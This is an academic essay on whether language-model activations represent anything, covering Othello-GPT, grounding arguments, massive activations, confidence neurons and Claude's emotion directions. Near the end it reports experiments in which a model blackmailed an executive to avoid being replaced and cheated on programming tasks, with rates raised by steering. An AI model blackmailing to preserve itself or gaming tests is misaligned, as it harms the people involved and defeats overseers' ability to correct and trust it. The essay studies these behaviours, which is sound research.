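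In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. They assigned a token to each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and gave the network no information about the rules, the board or which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

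In games it hadn't seen, the version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation doesn't explain this. An Othello game can open with any of four moves. Li's team trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with one of them, C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's top choice was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

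The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only multiply and add, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer of the network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer. The extra layer alone can't explain this accuracy, because probes of the same kind were wrong at least 25 per cent of the time on an untrained network.

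*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares studying a network trained on game moves to finding out how an unseen listener calls out legal moves in your game. You discover two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. This suggests that the listener bases its calls on the seeds, and you could check by moving one and seeing whether the calls change.

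Li's team did the equivalent by changing the network's activations. If the probe classified a disc on E6 as white, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers partly undid it. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten and counted one error for each illegal move included and one for each legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The second result is more impressive, because such positions can't have appeared in training.

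In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent by training them to label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method had, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 when the activations were left alone. Adding the vector for "empty", which erases a disc, left an average of only 0.02 errors.

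Nanda's team used the same trained network as Li's team, so the apparent need for complicated probes came from the researchers' choice of labels. Even the label "mine" is slightly inaccurate, because the network predicts both players' moves and is neither player. If an activation represents anything about E6, it is something like *holds a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is*.

The result isn't limited to one network design. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a finding by Hazineh and colleagues that linear representations of the board appear even in a one-layer transformer and grow stronger in deeper ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board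 without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. It is stronger evidence that the features match the board, but the interventions are still better evidence that a network uses those features.

### Local rules and incoherent maps

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move of a game, Othello-GPT had often settled on the right moves at a layer where the probes still got some squares wrong. This doesn't fit the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. Few squares are empty this late in a game, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet when the researchers altered the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, the moves still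 changed as they should, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network seems to have several ways of finding a legal move, and to use its representation of the board even when it could manage without it.

Later research that Millière and Buckner describe suggests that the network learned a "bag of heuristics" for working out the board, rather than a single procedure. The bag holds many separate, sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is usually right. One rule might apply only when someone has just played A4 and B4 already holds a disc.

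This counts against the idea that Othello-GPT contains the rules of Othello in some compact form, but not against the claim that an activation represents what is on square E6. Similarly, a man may judge the time from shadows, traffic and hunger, without any general method, and still form an opinion about the time and act on it.

Another line of criticism is that legal moves are weak evidence that a network represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

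So they devised stricter tests. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different positions, it should allow at least one continuation after one list that it doesn't allow after the other. They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and some from random wandering.

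| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Score for treating the same position alike | Score for finding what separates different positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 in both of the last columns. The street map that best fitted the directions from the network trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The flaws also affected performance. The network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 66 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent.

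A network can therefore carry accurate information about which intersection it has reached without having a coherent map of how the intersections connect. The scores may overstate the problem, though, because a network trained only on shortest routes does not need to learn about legal turns that no sensible driver would take. It may model drivers well even if it models the streets poorly. The network trained on random routes, which go everywhere, handled detours much better. It still gave valid routes 74 per cent of the time when random legal turns replaced three quarters of its own.

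The Othello results follow the same pattern. Li's network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and produced nearly perfect games whatever moves the researchers forced. Nanda's team had studied that second network, so the 2024 tests on balance support the claim that it tracks the board.

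Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked instead at what a network learns next. They give every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network a little further on a few labelled lists of moves. A network that organises its information by board position should then give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same board. They repeat this with many sets of labels and calculate:

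*R* = E[1(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′)) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are lists of moves, φ(*x*) is the board that *x* leads to, and *m*_D is the network after training on the set of labels *D*. The expression in brackets is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they don't, and E denotes the average. If two lists lead to the same board and the network labels them alike in 60 of 100 trials, *R* is 0.6 for that pair, not much better than the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. A companion measure is used to check that lists leading to different boards don't all get the same label.

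The Othello networks tended only weakly to generalise by board position. Instead, they tended to group move lists that allowed the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. Similarly, a network trained on the orbits of planets predicted very accurately where a planet would go next. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on the planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems.

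This is good evidence that the networks hadn't learned general theories they could apply to new problems, but weaker evidence about what their activations represented before the extra training. On Shea's theory, a state's content depends on how the system performs its own task, and Othello-GPT's task is to predict legal moves. If keeping track of E6 helps with that task, an activation can represent E6 whether or not the network could reuse it to learn something else. So the interventions support the claim that Othello-GPT represents individual squares, though the tests of 2024 and 2025 show that representing squares is much less than representing the game.

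Millière and Buckner also point out that nobody has found evidence that the network plays out possible sequences of moves in advance, as a rat may do when planning a route. The network may therefore not meet Gładziejewski's condition that a system be able to use its map of something when the thing isn't there.

### Matching text or matching the world

Othello is an easy case because the moves and rules together completely determine the board. Nobody played the 20 million random games, so the network could track boards that existed only as consequences of lists of moves. By contrast, text about Poland cannot determine which city is its capital, however much of it there is, because the government could move the capital after the text was written.

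In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the word to one. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

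Some researchers reply that a network's activations can match the structure of the world even if the network has no direct contact with it. Williams (2025) examines this reply in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He cites a study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produced in BERT and two other models with a standard map of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models' activations along which events are arranged by date and places by location.

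Structural matches are easy to find, so Williams asks whether the models exploit these. A match with colours might be a coincidence or a by-product. People write about navy and turquoise in similar contexts because the colours are similar, so a network that had learned only which words occur together would match the colours too.

Williams divides the question of exploitation into two parts, one of which is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relations that match something outside. For example, the shades of a person's neurons might happen to match some pattern in the street, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades.

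In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory holds that a relation between activations, such as closeness, represents something only if some operation in the network computes with it. Transformers have such an operation: attention, the step that mixes information between tokens. It combines the vectors of two tokens by the same arithmetic that a linear probe applies to an activation and a direction, and the result helps determine how much one token affects the other. Recurrent networks, an older kind, compress everything they have read into one vector and have no operation that compares the vectors of different words. The same pattern of distances could therefore represent relations between colours in a transformer but not in a recurrent network.

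This condition is hard to meet in practice. Attention applies learned transformations to activations before comparing them, so two activations that look close to a researcher may not be close after those transformations. To show that the colour match represents anything, a researcher would have to find the operation that uses it.

Williams's best example of this kind of sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who studied how language models name capital cities. The models seemed to add roughly the same vector to the activation for any country to get its capital. For instance, if "Poland" were (5, 1) and the added vector were (0, 3), the result (5, 4) would lead to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the vector from the Polish case to the activation for China, the model moved towards "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

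Williams also asks which match explains the model's success, and the answer depends on what we count as success. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it, and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams decides which task a model has by looking at its training, as Shea would. Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for "Warsaw" because people write that, whether or not it is true. When developers later fine-tune the model on people's ratings of how helpful and honest its answers are, the model can be penalized for a false answer *because* the answer is false. Williams therefore thinks that a fine-tuned model can have the task of saying what is true.

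Even a model whose task is to predict text might represent the real capitals as a step towards its prediction. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the right answer and then alter it. Williams proposes an experiment to test this. People often mention Sydney with Australia and Lagos with Nigeria, although neither city is the capital. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit either the real capitals or the cities people mention most more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

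Nobody had done this experiment when Williams wrote. The closest study he found was from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues moved two models' activations for city names away from the positions that matched the cities' latitude and longitude. The models became much worse at saying which country a city was in. But Chen's team didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing a match between the activations and the statistics of text. They also judged the answers by whether they were true, although neither model had been fine-tuned to tell the truth. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the real world, but that the evidence doesn't yet show that they do.

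### The vector grounding problem

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything, if each symbol leads only to more symbols, as in a dictionary for a language you don't know. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about the vectors in a language model. They hold that a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

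They think the first requirement is easy to meet. People write about rain partly because it rains, so text carries traces of the weather, and a network trained on text can pick them up. The link is indirect, as is our own link to quarks and ancient cities, which most of us know only from books and teachers. Williams is less sure, because people also write about rain that fell long ago, might fall or falls only in novels. A word may therefore carry very little information about whether the thing it names is present. This worry seems fair to me for current weather, but less so for lasting facts. If most writers who mention the capital of Poland call it Warsaw, and would mostly stop if the capital moved, their text carries information about the capital even though some of it is fiction.

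Selection is harder to establish. In 2021 Patrick Butlin doubted that predicting the next token could give a network's states the function of carrying information about the world, since the training rewards only a match with text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main reply is that developers also fine-tune chatbots for factual accuracy. Whether an answer succeeds then depends on how the world is, and the training keeps internal states that help produce true answers. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but keeping track of the board was a good way to predict them.

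The tentative reply may be better. Natural selection favors frogs only for leaving offspring, but a frog's internal state can still have the function of indicating food. Similarly, a network's states might have the function of carrying information about capitals because that was how the network predicted text. Williams's experiment would test whether it predicted text using facts about capitals or only facts about words.

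The reply from fine-tuning has a gap, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers reward what they believe is true. If they all think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training will favour "Sydney". So we could say that the training selects states for tracking what raters believe, just as we could say that evolution selected the frog's state for tracking small dark moving things. A defender can answer that raters' beliefs matter only because they are usually true, but that seems to describe what the developers hoped for more than what the training did. The gap is narrower when raters look things up or a computer checks the answer, as it can in arithmetic.

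On this account, a camera or a robot body doesn't guarantee content about the world. A model that receives images may have learned only about patterns of pixels, and a chatbot that passes instructions to a robot doesn't gain such content merely because the robot moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is different when a single network learns from the results of a robot's actions, as some recent ones do, since training can then select states because they help the robot grasp a cup. They also warn that a network's contents may not line up with human concepts. Othello-GPT is a mild example, since researchers looked for "black" and "white" before they found "mine" and "yours".

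### A network from the swamp

Suppose a random-number generator filled a file with exactly the weights of the trained Othello-GPT. This won't happen, because the network has 25 million weights, and even if each could take only two values, the chance would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 7.5 million. Still, the accidental network would pass every test that the trained one passes. Probes would read its board with the same accuracy, and changing E6 would change its moves in the same way.

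If content requires a history of selection, none of this accidental network's states represents a square. Davidson's Swampman raised the same problem, but networks make it sharper, because the trained file and the accidental one could be stored on the same disk. If someone lost the labels, nobody could ever tell which file held the network with content. An ordinary copy of the trained file is in a better position, because training selected its weights.

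Shea's theory makes this result less strict, because states can gain content by helping a system to persist. If people kept the accidental file, and deleted others, because it chose legal moves, its success would begin to explain why it still existed. But its states would then gain content without any change to its weights, and a network that nobody kept for its success would never gain any. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might also give an artificial system functions, so perhaps a person who found the file and used it could give it functions too.

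As with the swamp frog, history matters less for explaining what the accidental network does than for calling anything it does a *mistake*. If the network picks an illegal move, the move is wrong by the rules of Othello, but nothing in the network's past makes those rules the standard for its moves. Someone who thinks the intervention experiments alone establish representation should accept that the accidental network represents the board, but then needs a source other than history for the standard by which the network can be wrong.

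### Content from authors and readers

If a person has to give the accidental network its function, its content may be derived from that person's use of it, like the content of the words in Otto's notebook. Philosophers also call non-derived content original. Many philosophers think any content a language model has is derived.

Millière and Buckner report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to cultural technologies such as libraries. On this view, a model's sentence about Warsaw gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Emma Borg similarly argues that the words in a model's output keep their ordinary meanings because the model in effect defers to the community of speakers, but that the model lacks original intentionality. This explains how a chatbot's answer can be true or false even if the chatbot has no thoughts.

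Lederman and Mahowald noticed a difficulty for their own view. A model can draw a picture with typed characters, invent a name for one of its parts and keep using it. Nobody in the training data used the name for that part, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from the data.

The view also concerns words, which have conventional meanings, and no convention sets what the 300th entry of an activation means. So even if the meanings of a model's sentences were all derived, whether its activations represent anything could remain an open question. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, extends the objection to the activations. He says meaning always enters the system from outside, through the people who write the text, set the targets and interpret the output. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also tune simple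 controllers until they behave well, and asks what makes a language model different.

Content doesn't seem to be derived just because people did the selecting. Breeders chose pointers for their ability to find birds, but when a pointer smells a partridge, its state represents the partridge whether or not a breeder interprets it that way. The dog would still find the bird if every breeder had died. Kryszak's question is harder, because a thermostat tuned by engineers also seems to meet the requirements set by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Either they accept that the thermostat represents the temperature, as Lee and Calder are willing to say of some detectors, or they need a further condition that language models meet and thermostats don't.

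### Content and consciousness

John Searle argued in 1980 that a man could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for moving symbols around, without understanding any Chinese. He later connected original content with consciousness. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality do the same, holding that original content comes from what conscious experience is like. One of them is Mendelovici, who thinks the uncle's dread represents a threat belonging to nothing. If this view is right, probes and interventions can't show that a network has original content, because they don't show whether it is conscious.

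The view has an advantage over theories of information and function, which make it hard to determine whether the frog's state represents a fly, food or something small and dark. A person who thinks of lunch seems to know immediately that she is thinking of lunch and not of a pattern on her retina, and consciousness might be what makes her thought about lunch.

But it isn't obvious how consciousness does this. James's toothaches are conscious and exactly alike, yet they don't represent each other. If Othello-GPT were conscious, we would still need to explain why an activation was about E6 and not E7, and the explanation would presumably mention how the network uses that activation to choose moves. The view also implies that the unconscious processes of human vision have content only in a secondary sense, although psychologists explain illusions by saying that such processes misrepresent lengths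 and distances.

Goldstein and Levinstein set these theories aside when they argue that language models represent the world. They allow that models might have representations under such theories, but say it is hard to tell whether an AI has the required experiences. Setting the theories aside is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion conditional. A reader who accepts phenomenal intentionality can accept the results of every experiment on Othello-GPT, agree that the network has states that carry information and guide its moves, and still conclude that those states are about the board only in the way a map in a drawer is about the place it shows.

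### Interpretation from behaviour

Other philosophers think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of what it does, so they see no need to look inside the network. Shea's *Representation and Agency* connects this approach with Daniel Dennett, who called it taking the intentional stance.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a strong version for language models in 2025. According to Millière and Buckner, they start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. They hold that we are good at recognising answers, and see no reason to distrust this ability when the answer comes from a machine. They then argue that answering a question requires understanding it, believing the answer and intending to give it. So if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answers questions, we are also justified in attributing those states to it.

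A sceptic will object to the first step. We also say that a search engine answers questions and that a calculator knows the square root of two, but few people conclude that they have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot fits the description far better, because it can explain its answer, correct it and apply it to a new case. A harder objection is based on Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, in which a machine holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table of all possible conversations. We could interpret its behaviour in the same way, but nothing inside it works anything out. Language models aren't such tables, since they produce text that isn't in their training data, but we know this from studying how they work as well as from talking to them.

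The swamp case is easy for interpretation-based views, because the accidental network behaves exactly like the trained one and so has whatever states the trained one has. Incoherence matters more on these views, however. Shea points out that if representing consists in a pattern of behaviour, the behaviour has to be coherent, whereas real internal representations could conflict with each other. So a chatbot that changes its answer when someone rephrases the question is a problem for Cappelen and Dever in a way it isn't for Coelho Mollo and Millière. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have representations, but they think this instability leaves open whether chatbots have beliefs and desires.

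### Belief, understanding and consciousness

One can accept that a network represents something and deny that it believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory of belief requires some disposition to act as well as an internal representation. Othello-GPT uses its state for E6 only to help determine which moves are legal. The network doesn't try to win, and it can't use the state to answer a question about E6 or to decide whether to keep playing. People also have many representations of this kind, since their visual systems track edges and shadows that they have no beliefs about.

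Whether these networks understand anything is less clear, because people disagree about how much understanding involves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that Othello-GPT does, on the grounds that it learned an internal model of the rules and the board from lists of moves alone. That may be right in a modest sense of the word. But we normally expect someone who understands a subject to be able to apply their knowledge to new problems. We wouldn't say a student understood gravity if they could predict every orbit but gave a different law of gravity for each solar system. The experiments by Vafa and colleagues suggest that Othello networks are bad at applying what they have learned to new problems.

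Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman likewise argues that language models have representations but leaves open whether these amount to beliefs, concepts or knowledge, and whether they are about the world or only text. Only someone who thinks content requires consciousness can argue from representation to consciousness, and that person would need evidence that the network is conscious before agreeing that it represents anything.

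## Network states that affect output without seeming to stand for anything

The activation for square E6 in Othello-GPT is a good candidate for a representation because it has a square to track. Other network states affect the output at least as much, but it is hard to name anything they track. They are a network's closest equivalent to the uncle's dread in what they do, though perhaps not in how they feel.

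### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a few of the numbers inside many language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a middle layer. Their median size is about 0.2, but up to four of them are in the hundreds or thousands. These large numbers occur only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, always in the same two places in the token's vector. They appear suddenly at the second layer and stay almost constant until the thirtieth.

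Their size hardly depends on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun's team changed all of these numbers at the layer where they first appear and then let the model run as usual:

| Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
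| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero made no difference.

The model did just as well when the team set these values to their average, which removes any information carried by their variation but keeps their size. Its performance therefore depends on the values being large, but not on their varying. If the team had only set them to zero, the effect would have looked like that of erasing grammatical number, and we might have concluded that the model was using some information the values carried.

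Massive activations affect a model's output through attention. Each token has to divide a fixed amount of attention among itself and the tokens before it, even when none of them is relevant. Once massive activations appear, most of this attention goes to the tokens that hold them, which researchers call attention sinks. The sinks then add nearly the same vector to every token, like the constant *b* in the equation *y* = *wx* + *b*. Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training small GPT-2 models. A model with such a constant built into its attention step performed as well as the standard model and never developed massive activations.

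Later work has revealed more about the causes of massive activations and the problems they create than about any meaning they might have. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they grew so large in Google's Gemma-3 that they exceeded the limit of a common number format, about 65,000, and turned into infinities. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single entry in the input to one part of the network. They appear when that entry is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

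A value of 2,500 indicates that a token is the first in the text or the first full stop, but that may not be enough for these numbers to represent the start of the text. The GPT-2 model with the built-in constant performed equally well without marking any token in this way. The first token seems to be just a convenient place to keep a constant, because every later token can attend to it. If so, the correlation with the start of the text doesn't help explain the model's success, and on Shea's theory it doesn't give the numbers any content. Sun's team ran this comparison only on a small model, so larger ones might also use the numbers to mark the start.

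Some networks that classify images have extra tokens, called registers. The researchers who introduced them suggested that they gather information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced every register value at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. The largest network's accuracy stayed at 87.0 per cent, so the registers can't have been supplying much information about the particular image.

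Massive activations resemble the cognitive states that Adams and Aizawa compare to punctuation marks. These activations don't even mediate the text's effect on the output, because they stay the same when the text changes.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

A network can become less confident about the next word while still ranking the same word as most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that have this effect in models such as GPT-2.

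Some neurons, called entropy neurons, work mainly through a step that rescales each activation to a standard size. Suppose the final activation is (3, 0). The first entry is the score for "is" over "are", and no word's score depends on the second entry. The formula that turned a probe's score into a probability gives "is" about 95 per cent. If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the second entry, the activation becomes (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Rescaling it to its earlier length of 3 gives (1.8, 2.4). "Is" is still the more likely word, but its probability has fallen to about 86 per cent. The entropy, which measures uncertainty, has risen from 0.28 to 0.59 bits, although the neuron added nothing to either word's score.

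Token frequency neurons instead move the model's probabilities towards or away from words' overall frequencies. Those frequencies are the best guess for someone who hasn't read the sentence. The study found that models' probabilities generally get closer to these frequencies as the models become less confident.

Unlike massive activations, entropy neurons vary with the text, so they carry information about something. An entropy neuron might represent a fact about the text, such as that the sentence is hard to continue, or a fact about the network, such as that it is uncertain about the next word. Or it might lower the network's confidence without representing anything, as a dimmer switch lowers a light.

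If a state represents that the network is undecided, it is a higher-order representation, meaning a representation of one of the system's own states. Sprevak and Fallon report that Patrick Butlin concluded in 2026 that there is some evidence that language models have such representations, but that it isn't conclusive. They also describe a paper by Megan Peters and Hojjat Azimi Asrari, who argue that the brain has higher-order representations of how likely it is to have seen something correctly. On their view, the brain makes these estimates the same way it estimates what is out there, by combining the available information with prior expectations.

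A system can be uncertain without representing its own uncertainty. A forecaster who gives rain a 50 per cent chance is thinking about the rain and need not be thinking about her own mind. Similarly, a network that gives "is" and "are" equal probabilities is uncertain between them whether or not anything inside it represents that uncertainty.

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a system is responding to something in the world or to a representation of its own state. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a creature trained to make a sound when it sees red. The creature would make the same sound whether it was responding to the red apple in front of it or to a representation of its own experience of red. The essay adds that in some cases there may be no clear difference between the two, even in theory.

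To test whether an entropy neuron responds only to difficult text, a researcher could leave the text alone and alter the activations in earlier layers so that the network becomes undecided. If the neuron responds, it isn't just responding to difficult text. But the arms of Watt's governor also respond to the speed of their own engine, and van Gelder denied that they represent it. Someone who agrees with him will say that an entropy neuron likewise regulates the network's confidence without representing it.

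In a related experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations to see how this affected what the model reported about its own state. In some situations, models detected the addition and named the concept correctly. This is better evidence than a conversation, because the researcher knows which concept he added. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that it may be premature to conclude that models introspect, because the models might succeed by matching patterns in superficial cues. They also argue that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection.

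Part of the dispute is over what counts as introspection. On what *Missing the Subject* calls the "lightweight account", a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour. The paper objects that this doesn't pick out a distinct ability. Entropy neurons illustrate the problem. If one of them represented the network's indecision, and we counted that indecision as a mental state, then on this account the network would be introspecting every time the neuron made it more cautious about a verb. Few people would take that as a sign of self-awareness.

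### Emotion directions in Claude

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has studied states that look more like moods. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling particular emotions, with 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. If activations for stories about fear averaged (4, 1) and the overall average was (1, 1), the direction for fear would be (3, 0). They then removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

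These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says that he feels great, has just taken some Tylenol and is no longer in pain. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the direction for "terrified" became more active in the later layers, although the user expressed no fear.

A direction for fear could be active because the network represents the concept of fear, because it represents someone as afraid, or because its processing has shifted in a way that resembles a fearful mood. The study has some evidence on each.

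In the early layers, a direction responded about equally whether the user said he was feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it. At that stage, the network seems to represent only the concept of the emotion. By the late layers, the response to the negated sentence had dropped almost to zero.

In other tests, the researchers wrote passages in which two people felt different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, even by a word such as "her", the direction for that person's emotion became active and activity along the other direction stayed low. This is good evidence that the network represents particular characters as having particular emotions. These representations could also be wrong, for example if the direction for fear became active at a mention of the calm friend. The character may not exist, but a representation can be of something that doesn't exist, such as the ghost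 in the boy's attic.

Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of emotion directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party to the conversation. The same sets worked when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they didn't find a separate set for Claude's own emotions. So a direction for fear doesn't by itself determine who is afraid.

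The evidence for something like a mood comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. In one test, an early version of the model played an assistant at a company and read emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the direction for "desperate", at 5 per cent of the typical activation's size, raised the rate to 72 per cent. Subtracting that direction or adding the one for "calm" reduced it to zero.

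They also gave the model seven programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Using twice the earlier strength, they found that the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they added it. In one of these trials, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. A mood can similarly change what a person does without entering their thoughts.

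But the researchers kept the direction switched on, whereas a mood lasts on its own. Without intervention, activity along the emotion directions mostly rises and falls with the passage the model is reading or writing. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on conversations in which a character had an emotion but often hid it or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so the researchers didn't claim to have found a lasting state. The model may instead retrieve a character's emotion from earlier tokens when it is relevant, rather than maintain a state that lasts like a mood.

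The researchers found one change that did persist across topics. Training the model to be an assistant made directions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The pattern of changes was nearly the same for neutral and upsetting questions, with a correlation of 0.90. This is more like a temperament than a mood, because it comes from the weights and not from anything in the conversation.

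Emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the emotion directions the study found in Claude influence its output without doing this. It also observes that human emotions don't have uniform signatures in the brain, so finding one consistent direction for each emotion makes Claude look less like us. This second point seems weaker, because averaging activations over many stories will produce a single direction for each emotion however much the activations vary.

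None of this shows that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply subjective experience or address whether AI systems could have it. Researchers can often find an object for Claude's states, such as a character in a story, but have no evidence of a feeling, whereas the uncle has a feeling and can't find its object.

### Instructions and triggers

These states may be instructions, so it may be a mistake to look for what they describe. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) gives the example of a blueprint that specifies where a builder should raise a wall.

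Many states bring about behaviour without representing it. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward sees no reason to call the firing a command, and she calls such a state a trigger. On her account, a state represents an outcome only if it can bring about that outcome through different behaviours and small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Her example is a state of the premotor cortex, a region that helps to control movement, that leads a monkey to grasp an object. The monkey can use different fingers and start from different positions, depending on the object. The state's content explains how the monkey manages to grasp things in varying circumstances.

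Massive activations fail this test because they contribute to everything the model does rather than to any particular behavior. Ward says the same of states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced, which help someone throw a ball but don't represent throwing.

An entropy neuron helps lower the network's confidence, but apparently has only one main way of doing so. Ward argues similarly that the arms of Watt's governor don't represent how far the valve should open, because they can move it only through one linkage. One could object that lowering confidence in "is" and lowering confidence in "Warsaw" are different behaviours. Ward considers a parallel objection about the heart, which can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. She suggests that which behaviours count as different might depend on what we are trying to explain, or on the part of the system that uses the state. She accepts that neither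 reply is complete, but both seem to count against treating the entropy neuron as a representation, because the rescaling step works the same way whatever the words are. A better candidate for a representation would be an earlier state that made the network cautious by using entropy neurons in some cases and token frequency neurons in others.

The direction for "desperate" is harder to classify. It led to blackmail in one experiment and cheating in another, so it isn't tied to one behaviour. The model blackmailed to avoid being replaced and cheated to pass the tests, and both goals came from the situation. The direction seems to have changed how far the model would go to reach whatever goal it had, which makes it more like the sensitivity setting on a smoke alarm than an instruction.

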